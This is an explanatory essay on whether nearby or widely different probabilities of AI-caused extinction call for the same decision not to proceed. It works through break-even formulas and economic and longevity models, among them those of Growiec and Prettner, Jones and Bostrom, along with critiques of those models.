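# Do different small chances of catastrophe call for the same refusal to proceed?

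## What does the argument say, and when is it valid?

Some projects carry a chance of catastrophe, an outcome so bad and so hard to reverse that it dominates the decision whether to go ahead. Designers of reactors and aircraft have long estimated such chances, and AI researchers now do the same for artificial intelligence. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Some people conclude that beyond a certain point the exact probability stops mattering. They reason that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance are both so far above what anyone should accept that the difference cannot decide whether a project goes ahead.

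Suppose a laboratory has built a machine that will bring great benefits if it works and kill every human being if it fails. The safety team puts the chance of failure at 5 percent, and the director refuses to switch the machine on. A month later the team finds an error in its calculations and raises the figure to 6 percent. The director still refuses, and she has nothing new to decide. A colleague who asked her to reconsider because of the new figure would seem to have misunderstood her reason for refusing.

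Much of the recent public argument about AI takes this form. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, cited that figure alongside the 10 to 20 percent estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is forceful whether the chance is 10 percent or 12. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same month, wrote that the industry is not on track to bring the risk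 of losing control of AI down "to an acceptable level" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). That phrase implies a threshold, and Christiano evidently thinks the present risk is above it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim about 5 and 6 percent is modest, and two related claims are stronger. People who set out to defend one of the three often end up defending another, so it helps to name each one.

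- The near-pair claim: two nearby chances, such as 5 and 6 percent, get the same verdict.
- The wide-range claim: widely different chances, such as 1 and 90 percent, get the same verdict, because all of them exceed the risk threshold. (A risk threshold is a stated probability of a stated harm above which a project may not go ahead.)
- The any-chance claim: every chance above zero gets the same verdict, and the verdict is no.

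A reader's comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes nearly the pure wide-range claim. The reader thinks that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since either chance should be cut by a few orders of magnitude. The campaign group PauseAI makes a looser version of this appeal. Its *List of p(doom) values* collects well-known people's estimates and ends by telling visitors that "however high" their own figure is, they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future. But the list includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose entry reads "less likely than an asteroid", and that estimate is below almost any reasonable threshold. The appeal can apply to someone who shares it only if any chance at all is too much, or if the objection is to gambling with other people's lives without their permission,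 which does not depend much on the odds.

Some people hold the any-chance claim without qualification. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a commenter on the post *wizards and prophets of ai draft for comment* wrote that if there is a chance that AI kills everyone, that is reason enough to pause. Another commenter replied, "Any chance? A one in a million chance? 1e-12?"

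The two weaker claims don't help to answer that question, because even together they don't entail the any-chance claim. If the threshold is 0.5 percent, the rule forbids the machine at 5 and 6 percent, so the near-pair claim is true, and at 1 and 90 percent, so the wide-range claim is true. But it permits the machine at 0.1 percent, so the any-chance claim is false. The near-pair claim doesn't entail the wide-range claim either. If the threshold is 4 percent, the rule forbids the machine at 5 and 6 percent but permits it at 1 percent.

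The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) also argues directly against the any-chance claim in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back seat, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family declines. But if the driver proposed a milder manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, Häggström would not object, because he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He adds that crossing a street also carries some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, surely greater than 10⁻³⁰, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Anyone who refused every chance of catastrophe would have to stay at home, but that also carries some chance of catastrophe. So there must be a line between acceptable and unacceptable chances.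 Häggström declines to say exactly where his own line is, but he places it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

One standard way to find the line is to compute expected values. To get the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A bet that wins 10 dollars with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4 dollars, which is the average gain per bet over many such bets.

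For the machine, let refusal count as zero. If the machine works, the world gains B compared with refusal. If it fails, the world loses L compared with refusal. Both are amounts of value and not of money, so any judgement that a tenth car is worth less than a first is already inside them. With p for the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of proceeding is

(1 − p)B − pL, which is the same as B − p(B + L).

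This is above zero exactly when

p < B/(B + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which proceeding and not proceeding have equal expected value. It depends only on the ratio of L to B. The break-even is 10 percent if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as success is good, and 0.1 percent if it is 999 times as bad. It reaches zero only if L is infinite or B is zero. So for a project with real benefits, expected value could support the any-chance claim only if L is infinite. Infinite L is a poor basis for the claim, though, because refusal also leaves some chance of human extinction from other causes and so would be infinitely bad too.

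The formula has a long history in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the basic result: a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a patient who has the disease and the harm is what it does to a patient who does not. In our case, refusal is the treatment and a machine that would fail is the disease. The benefit of refusal is L, the loss avoided if the machine would have failed, and the harm is B, the gain forgone if it would have worked. The doctor's threshold becomes 1/(1 + L/B), which is B/(B + L) again.

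Medicine also offers a simple explanation of why nearby probabilities often lead to the same decision. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold that links evidence, which comes in degrees, to a doctor's decision either to act or not to act. Many different probabilities must therefore lead to each decision.

The break-even probability of catastrophe depends on how bad the catastrophe is relative to how good success is. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good (L = 99B), the break-even probability is 1 percent. If it is 17 times as bad (L = 17B), the break-even probability is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

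| Chance of catastrophe | Value of proceeding if L = 99B | Value of proceeding if L = 17B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +0.82B |
| 5% | −4B | +0.10B |
| 6% | −5B | −0.08B |
| 10% | −9B | −0.80B |
| 90% | −89B | −15.20B |

With L = 99B, the director is right to refuse at both 5 percent and 6 percent. With L = 17B, she should switch the machine on at 5 percent and leave it off at 6, so the correction that seemed pointless reverses the decision, and her colleague had good reason to ask her to think again. The near-pair claim is true in the first example because both chances are above the threshold. Their closeness does not make it true, since two different chances can have the threshold between them however close they are.

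Whether a machine that might kill everyone belongs to the first example or the second depends on how good success would be. Perhaps it belongs to the first, but some people expect a great deal from success.

### Equally forbidden is not equally bad

In the first example the verdict is the same at both figures and the expected loss is not. It goes from 4B to 5B, a quarter larger. (The chance itself has grown by only a fifth. The expected loss grows faster because there is also slightly less chance of the benefits that were offsetting it.)

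The difference is easier to see in lives. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone means 400 million expected deaths, and a 6 percent chance means 480 million, or 80 million more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers a change a tenth of that size. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction from AI by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, and that this would surely be worth doing.

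Defenders of the near-pair claim tend to overlook a further consequence of the arithmetic. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the value of proceeding by a hundredth of (B + L), wherever on the scale it falls. In the second example, where the extra point reverses the verdict, the loss is 0.18B. In the first, where the verdict stays the same, the loss is B, as much as everything that success would bring. The worse the catastrophe is relative to the benefits, the further the threshold falls below 5 percent, and the more safely the director can ignore the correction when she answers yes or no. But a worse catastrophe also means that each point lowers the value of running the machine by more, which matters if it runs after all. So the reason for thinking that the sixth point cannot change the verdict is also a reason for thinking that it matters a great deal in any decision where something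 other than a plain refusal is possible.

If the director keeps refusing, however, the extra percentage point adds no expected deaths, because a machine that stays off kills nobody at either figure. The 80 million expected deaths apply only if the director turns the machine on.

For the same reason, sharpening an estimate can be a waste of effort. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor has two thresholds when a further test is on offer. She withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests only in between, where the test is worth its risks. If no result could change what she does, she should not order the test. A reader of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends the same order of work for AI policy: choose the p(doom) values at which policy would change (0.1 and 0.9 in the reader's illustration), check whether all plausible estimates lie between them,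 and only then decide whether more analysis is worth doing. On this view, the laboratory's safety team wasted its month as far as the decision to switch on the machine is concerned, though it may have learned something useful about how to repair the machine.

### What the argument takes for granted

Set out in full, the reasoning about the machine looks like this:

1. There is a threshold: a chance of catastrophe above which the project may not go ahead.
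2. The threshold lies well below 5 percent.
3. The choice is yes or no: proceed with the project as it stands, or do not.
4. The estimates are good enough to show that the chance is above the threshold.

Therefore the verdict at 5 percent and the verdict at 6 percent are the same, and it is no.

The argument is logically valid. If its four premises are true, its conclusion must also be true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The wide-range claim follows in the same way if the second premise uses "well below 1 percent".

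The first premise is the hardest to reject, since the alternatives are to accept every chance or to refuse every chance. It is easy to misunderstand, though, because a threshold and an estimate are both percentages attached to the same event. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once wrote that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. As Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, recounts, some readers took this for his estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, and one asked him why he believed it was "merely" 2 percent. He had said nothing of the kind. A person can accept a 2 percent risk and believe that the actual risk is 20, or a thousandth of a percent. When he did go on to give an estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI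 plays a central causal role in human extinction, it also came out at around 2 percent. On those two figures alone, Aaronson is a person for whom one percentage point could settle the matter. (He counts other things too, among them a similar or higher chance that AI plays a central role in saving humanity, and he comes down in favour of going on with extreme caution.)

Anyone who sets a threshold also has to specify whether it applies to a single release, a company or the whole enterprise. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one new AI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's model. If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases causes it is just over half. Someone who would never accept a 50 percent risk all at once could therefore reach it by repeatedly accepting 2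 percent.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Nothing in the logic sets the threshold at 1 percent rather than 5.6, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat the highest p(doom) that a benevolent planner would tolerate as an open question. Two people can agree about every fact and still choose different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this in their medical formula by including a term for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease. The same term can be added to the machine case. If L is 17B for one person, and another gives the catastrophe twice the weight, L is 34B for the second person and the break-even falls from 5.6 percent to 2.9. Chances of 5 and 6 percent, which got opposite verdicts before, now both call for refusal. People who disagree about whether the difference between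 5 and 6 percent can matter may well be weighing the catastrophe differently while agreeing about its probability.

The premise also assumes that there is only one threshold. The formula holds B and L fixed while p changes, and Djulbegovic and colleagues state the matching condition for medicine, that the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. That condition holds if the safety team is only correcting its arithmetic. But if the figure rose from 5 to 6 percent because the machine turned out to be more powerful than anyone had thought, B may have risen too, in which case the old threshold no longer applies. In another comment under Hanania's article, a reader suggests that this is the normal situation with AI, because a system clever enough to cure all diseases is also much more likely to be capable of killing everyone. Comparing a 5 percent project with a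 different 6 percent project raises the same difficulty, since the riskier one may be the only one whose benefits come close to justifying its risk.

As for the third premise, the director's choice is rarely as simple as the case makes it. She might be able to wait or pay for repairs, or she might have to choose between two dangerous machines. The size of the chance then matters, not only whether it falls above or below a threshold.

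Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no validated model or method produces the published figures for AI and that policymakers should not rely on them. If they are right, premise 4 fails for AI today. But with a threshold of 1 percent, the premise requires only good grounds for thinking that the chance is above 1 percent, not the ability to tell 5 percent from 6. Even a very rough estimate can provide those grounds. For example, an estimate that puts half the weight on 0.1 percent and half on 10 percent averages 5.05 percent, and a single choice by expected value depends only on that average.

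Even this much is disputed. Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the 25th percentile answer for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 1 percent, the median 10 percent and the 75th percentile 25 percent. Disempowerment includes outcomes other than everyone's death, so the figures for extinction alone would presumably be lower. Around a quarter of these researchers therefore put the chance at or below a threshold of 1 percent. The near-pair claim can't be used against them, because they don't think the chance is 5 or 6 percent.

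### Does it matter what anyone's p(doom) is?

The most direct defence of something like the wide-range claim is the LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. It argues that p(doom) is plausibly above 1 percent, and that nuclear war, pandemics and the other candidates plausibly each carry less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century. If so, AI is the most important of these risks even at 1 percent, and finding out where between 1 and 99 percent the true figure lies would not change priorities much. The post also suggests that a more precise figure would not change which projects people should take up. There is probably no project worth doing if p(doom) is between 90 and 99 percent but not if it is between 1 and 10, because in either case people should try as many things as possible, and quickly.

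This argument is about what to work on, which is a different decision from whether to switch on the machine. Its threshold depends on the size of the next-largest risk and does not involve B or L. Either argument could be sound even if the other fails.

In the comments, someone who works on prioritization disagreed, and would take robust and widely credible values for p(doom) over billions of dollars for reducing the risk, mainly because the probability can determine whether a policy helps or harms, as well as by how much. For example, a government deciding whether to race a rival to advanced AI might fear both causing an accident itself and what the rival would do with the technology. If letting the rival win carries a 10 percent chance of something as bad as an accident, then racing lowers the total danger if it brings a 1 percent chance of an accident, but multiplies the danger if it brings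 a 50 percent chance. The post's defender replied that a figure above 1 percent is enough to settle which policies help, because in a perfect world a 1 percent chance of extinction would make everybody very cautious. This does not seem to answer the objection, because the government in the example has no cautious option with a risk near zero and needs to know which of its two risks is bigger.

The defender also miscalculated in claiming that the starting point does not matter because cutting p(doom) from 10 percent to 1 and cutting it from 99 percent to 90 both make the expected value of the future ten times larger. Only the second cut does this, by raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 10. The first raises it from 90 percent to 99, a factor of 1.1. Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, which would have been better support for the defender's conclusion.

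Another critic, who had more success, granted that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably does not matter, but objected that people disagree even about the order of magnitude, and about whether the 1 percent refers to the next ten years or the next eighty. The author accepted "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" as probably a better way to put the thesis, but still maintained that anything over 1 percent is enough to rank AI first. This weakens the thesis considerably, because chances of 5 and 6 percent are of the same order of magnitude but chances of 1 and 90 percent are not. For purposes other than ranking, the revised thesis is close to the near-pair claim.

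Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to p(doom) on other grounds. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five complaints. First, he says the useful quantity is the chance of doom given some course of action. Second, people who give the same number may expect very different things to happen. Third, the numbers are rough log-odds, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it. Fourth, most people aren't trained to give calibrated probabilities. Fifth, in practice people use the number like an astrological sign, to tell others what sort of person they are.

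The complaint about actions applies most directly to the machine. In the formula, p is the chance of catastrophe if the project goes ahead, but a p(doom) is often something else. According to PauseAI's list, the 60 percent that its founder, Joep Meindertsma, does not assign to doom consists largely of "we can pause". Suppose a successful pause accounts for 50 of those 60 points. Then doom takes up 40 of the remaining 50, so his chance of doom if development continues is 80 percent. A reader who compared his headline figure of 40 percent with B/(B + L) would be using half the right number. The mistake may not change the verdict here, because both figures are so high, but with a headline figure of 1 or 2 percent it easily could.

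The remark about log-odds indirectly supports the near-pair claim. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and on that scale the step from 5 to 6 percent is about a fifteenth of the step from 5 to 50. Someone with only a rough sense of the odds could hardly tell 5 percent from 6. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, declines to give a figure. He is not confident in his answer, and he thinks that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses look more important than they are.

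Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several commenters could not see what this meant. One pointed out that any real policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether "prevent" means reducing it to 50 percent, 10, 1, or 0. Another, trying to supply a sensible reading, proposed a risk threshold under which the risk from AI should be no higher than roughly the background risk of nuclear war.

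## How large a chance of extinction could the benefits of advanced AI justify?

The case for refusing to proceed at both 5 and 6 percent depends on the threshold being well below 5 percent. Several researchers have calculated the threshold for advanced AI if expected value alone decided the matter, and their answers range from about 0.001 percent to 97 percent. These break-even calculations use only the value of a future without advanced AI and the value of one in which the AI works. They don't require an estimate of how dangerous AI is, so disagreement about the danger doesn't explain the range.

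If the AI fails, humanity dies out, and the models all give that outcome a value of zero. If the future without advanced AI is worth V₀ and the future with working AI is worth V₁, then extinction loses V₀ and success gains V₁ − V₀. The break-even probability B/(B + L) becomes

1 − V₀/V₁.

The break-even chance of extinction therefore depends only on how many times better the good future is than the ordinary one. If it is twice as good, the break-even is 50 percent, and if it is ten times as good, 90 percent. For the break-even to fall between 5 and 6 percent, the good future has to be between 5.3 and 6.4 percent better than the ordinary one. Some of the models do produce figures like these, although that is a surprisingly small gain to expect from a technology that might also kill everyone.

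### Getting richer faster

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner give the choice to an imaginary planner who acts for all of humanity. If people keep control of the economy, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, roughly as it has in the past. If an AI takes over the economy and has goals that fit human flourishing, growth is much faster. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 5 to 40 percent, and their optimistic case is 30 percent, about the pace at which computing hardware has improved. But if the AI has other goals, everybody dies at once.

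The planner values consumption, though not in proportion to its amount. Let C be consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum that keeps a person alive. Its value in any one year is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (At θ = 1 the formula turns into the logarithm of C, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value.) The planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year and adds up all the years to come, once at 1.75 percent growth to get V₀ and once at 30 percent growth to get V₁.

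At θ = 1 the break-even probability is about 45 percent. At θ = 1.5 it is 0.28 percent, and at θ = 2 it is about 0.001 percent. Going from 1 to 2 therefore divides the tolerable chance of extinction by about 40,000. In the other direction, at θ = 0.7, the good future is infinitely valuable even after discounting, and the planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, because most estimates drawn from people's behaviour put θ above 1, so their main answer is 0.28 percent. (One sentence of the paper prints 0.0028 percent, but its table and its summary both have 0.28.)

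The break-even risk falls sharply between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5 because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1 and none when θ is 1 or less. With θ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same value. Consumption that grows by 30 percent a year doubles every 2.3 years, so the gap between the good future and the ordinary one keeps widening. With θ = 1.5, the value of a year can never exceed 2, however rich people become, and people today are already close to that limit. The published figures match exactly if today's consumption is 47,000 times the bare minimum, which makes a year worth 1.99. Extinction would take away all of that value, while growth of any speed could raise it by at most half a percent, most of which ordinary growth would deliver in time anyway. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would raise the break-even risk only from 0.28 to 0.36 percent.

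### What is a year of life worth?

The figure of 47,000 appears to be a yearly consumption of 47,000 dollars measured against a minimum of one dollar, which nobody can live on for a year. This choice of units greatly affects the result. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the same formula with θ = 1.5 would give a break-even of 6.2 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a model that includes a way to check which ratio is reasonable. People regularly trade money against small risks of death, for instance when they demand higher pay for dangerous work, and economists use these trades to infer what a life is worth to the person living it. A typical American figure is 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or 250,000 dollars a year. Consumption per person is around 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth about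 six years of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner's utility function implies that their planner values a year of life at 11 years of consumption when θ = 1, which is close to the earlier figure. The value rises to about 430 years at θ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at θ = 2. If we change the minimum so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every θ, and keep the growth and discount rates the same, the break-evens change greatly.

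| θ | Published break-even | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Raising risk aversion from θ = 1 to θ = 2 still lowers the break-even chance, but by a factor of about seven instead of 40,000. The planner now accepts chances of 5 and 6 percent at both θ = 1.5 and θ = 2, having previously refused them. The very low published figures therefore depend as much on the implied value of life as on risk aversion.

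Growiec and Prettner give a reason for treating extinction as worse than the sum of individual deaths. A person who dies leaves relatives and children behind, while extinction leaves nobody, so humanity may rightly be more averse to its own end than people are to theirs. This could justify a figure above six, but the paper doesn't argue that it could justify 430. It treats any extra aversion as a change in the discount rate.

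Jones's own model works differently. He imagines an AI that society can leave running for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. (He says cheerfully that he made the risk figures up.) Another year is worth having as long as the extra consumption outweighs the lives at risk. That is so as long as

value of a year of life < growth rate / yearly chance of extinction,

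with the value of life again in years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because rich people have more to lose and less use for extra money. When it reaches 10, society should switch the AI off.

With θ = 1 it rises so slowly that the AI runs for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction over that time is 33 percent. With θ = 2 the AI runs for four and a half years, people end up 57 percent richer, and the total chance is 4 percent. With θ = 3 the total chance is 2 percent. Jones then doubles the yearly risk from 1 percent to 2 percent. The right-hand side drops to 5, which is below 6 from the outset, so the AI should never run, whatever θ is.

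These totals are the risks that society would have run by the best moment to stop. Break-even probabilities are somewhat higher. Suppose society could gain the 57 percent rise in consumption only through a single gamble. With θ = 2, Jones's utility function gives today's life a value of 6 and the richer life a value of 6.36, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.36, or 5.7 percent. Society should accept this gamble at 5 percent and decline it at 6. Even infinite consumption would be worth only 7, so its break-even risk is one in seven, or about 14 percent.

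This version of the model assumes that without AI the world would stay exactly as rich as it is now. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding ordinary growth and the possibility of a pause for safety work, both of which weaken the case for accepting a large risk. On the other hand, the figure of six is an average for Americans. With θ = 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years of consumption to a person who consumes half as much as the average, and that person would want the AI switched on even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Jones expects the rich and the poor to disagree about this gamble for that reason.

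### Living longer

Extra money can raise utility only up to a ceiling, which doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, or not in the same way. Jones treats this as the main exception to his cautious results. If AI also produced treatments that lowered death rates, both the gains and the losses would be in years of life, and large risks of extinction could be worth bearing even at a high θ.

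Suppose that AI did nothing for consumption but halved everyone's yearly chance of dying, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and that the planner discounts future years at 1 percent. A person can then expect 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 more discounted years of life without the AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67 with it. The break-even chance of extinction is 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. θ doesn't affect this result because consumption is the same in both futures.

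The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for his warnings about dangerous AI, centres his calculation on longevity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He objects to the popular comparison between building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and playing Russian roulette. A player can become safe by putting the gun down, but declining to build superintelligence would not make humanity safe, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

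His simplest model goes like this. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30.) If superintelligence works, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, and anyone who kept that rate for ever would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400. This exceeds 40 when

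x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent.

The formula is again 1 − V₀/V₁, with years of life in place of utility. Since 1,400 is 35 times 40, the gamble only has to succeed one time in 35.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence cured some diseases but left ageing alone, and life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the break-even would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if the years after the launch are twice as good as the years before. If the AI added 2.1 to 2.6 years to the average life, the break-even would be 5 to 6 percent. Anyone who expects AI to do more for health than that, and cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive, should accept both chances.

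The break-even chance of extinction also varies widely between people. In the modest case, where everyone gains 20 years, it is 67 percent for a person with 10 years left and 25 percent for a person with 60 years left. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy.

Discounting future years at 3 percent a year lowers the break-even from 97 percent to 44, because centuries of extra life in the far future then count for very little. The 40 years shrink to the equivalent of 18, and the 1,400 years to about 33. Few people value years of life in strict proportion to their number. In the simple model, a coin flip between doubling the rest of your life and dying on the spot is a fair bet, and Bostrom concedes that hardly anyone would take it. His later models allow for this with a figure from health economics, 0.26, which plays the same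 part for years of life as θ plays for consumption. With the 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, this mild correction lowers the break-even from 72 percent to 61.

In reply to a critic, Bostrom said his simple model is only meant to show that, given its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent. He added that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy.

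### Whose lives count?

Critics have mainly attacked the model's assumption that only people alive now count. Bostrom chose this deliberately and left the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the choice very odd for a philosopher who made his name by insisting on the importance of the far future. He calls Bostrom's statement of the restriction a deniability clause, and thinks an author is responsible for which calculation he publishes first and which he puts off. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation that counted only itself should have staked everything on the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

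Another commenter used a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then gives the same score to two launches. One has a 97 percent chance of killing everybody. The other is certain to kill 97 percent of people, and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous, but the first is worse for anybody who cares at all about what comes afterwards, because the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are fair, but neither reduces the loss of all later generations.

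How much counting future people changes the break-even chance of extinction depends on what refusal means. Suppose first that refusal is permanent, so that people born later live for 73 years each instead of 1,400. They too are then worse off without superintelligence. If there are a great many of them, counting them hardly changes the break-even, which is near 1 − 73/1,400, or about 95 percent.

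Suppose that refusal means waiting until the technology is safe, and that everyone now alive dies of old age before then. Future people get their 1,400 years whether we wait or launch successfully now. Only the present generation gains from launching now, but everyone loses if the launch goes wrong. With 100 future people for each person now alive, the value of waiting is 40 + 140,000 years per living person, and the value of a successful launch is 1,400 + 140,000. The break-even risk is just under 1 percent. With 1,000 future people, it is 0.1 percent. So if a safer launch is possible later, counting future generations lowers the break-even from 97 percent to less than 1 percent, and a risk of 5 or 6 percent is too high. The objection is a good one, but it needs this second assumption as well as the first.

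In the economic models, too, the acceptable risk depends on what future people stand to gain. In the simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, population size and the discount rate cancel out, because everyone who would lose from extinction would also share in the growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who cares more about the future has a lower discount rate, and the effect of that depends on θ. At θ = 1 and 30 percent growth, cutting the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent raises the break-even risk from 45 percent to 88 percent, because distant wealth counts for more. At θ = 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent, because faster growth then only brings people to the utility ceiling sooner, which is a temporary gain, while extinction is a permanent loss. The paper states that more patient people accept more risk, but its own numbers support this only when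 utility has no ceiling.

Because of discounting, the planner with θ = 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, who refuses a 0.3 percent chance of extinction today, would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At 3 percent a year, a loss 196 years away counts only 0.28 percent as much as the same loss now. Those who think people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive today will find this hard to accept, and they should be equally suspicious of the break-evens that come from the same discount rate.

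If humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction from dangers such as war and disease, it will eventually die out without superintelligence, so any gamble with some chance of removing that risk is better than refusing for ever. In an earlier model that Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when it gives humanity the highest chance of survival, regardless of wealth and longevity. Waiting another year makes the launch safer but exposes everyone to another year of background risk. If the background risk is b a year and safety work removes a fraction k of the launch risk each year, the two effects balance when the launch risk is about b/(b + k). Waiting should stop at this level, which is lower when the background risk is lower. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year gives a level of 1 percent. A government that feared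 for its own survival and put its background risk at 1 percent a year would stop waiting at 9 percent.

Some people would reject adding up life years at all. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A commenter on the forum defended the approach, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and that falling birth rates suggest this. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only the living as the correct view, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated one.

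### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

Giving full weight to future people can lead to extreme demands. Shulman and Thornley point out that the best-known argument from future generations implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so they think democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They add that governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives no weight to future generations, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

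Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works this out for AI. He assumes that somebody will develop the technology in any case, so the decision is no longer about whether to go ahead. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). How much of that is worth spending depends on what the money buys. Jones's rule is

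s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of a person's remaining life is about 180 years of consumption.

In his central case, the risk is 1 percent over the next decade, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. The best share is at least 1 percent in most of the cases he tries, but it falls to zero if the risk is low and spending would achieve little. He estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. These figures leave out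 future generations, and including them would raise the amounts.

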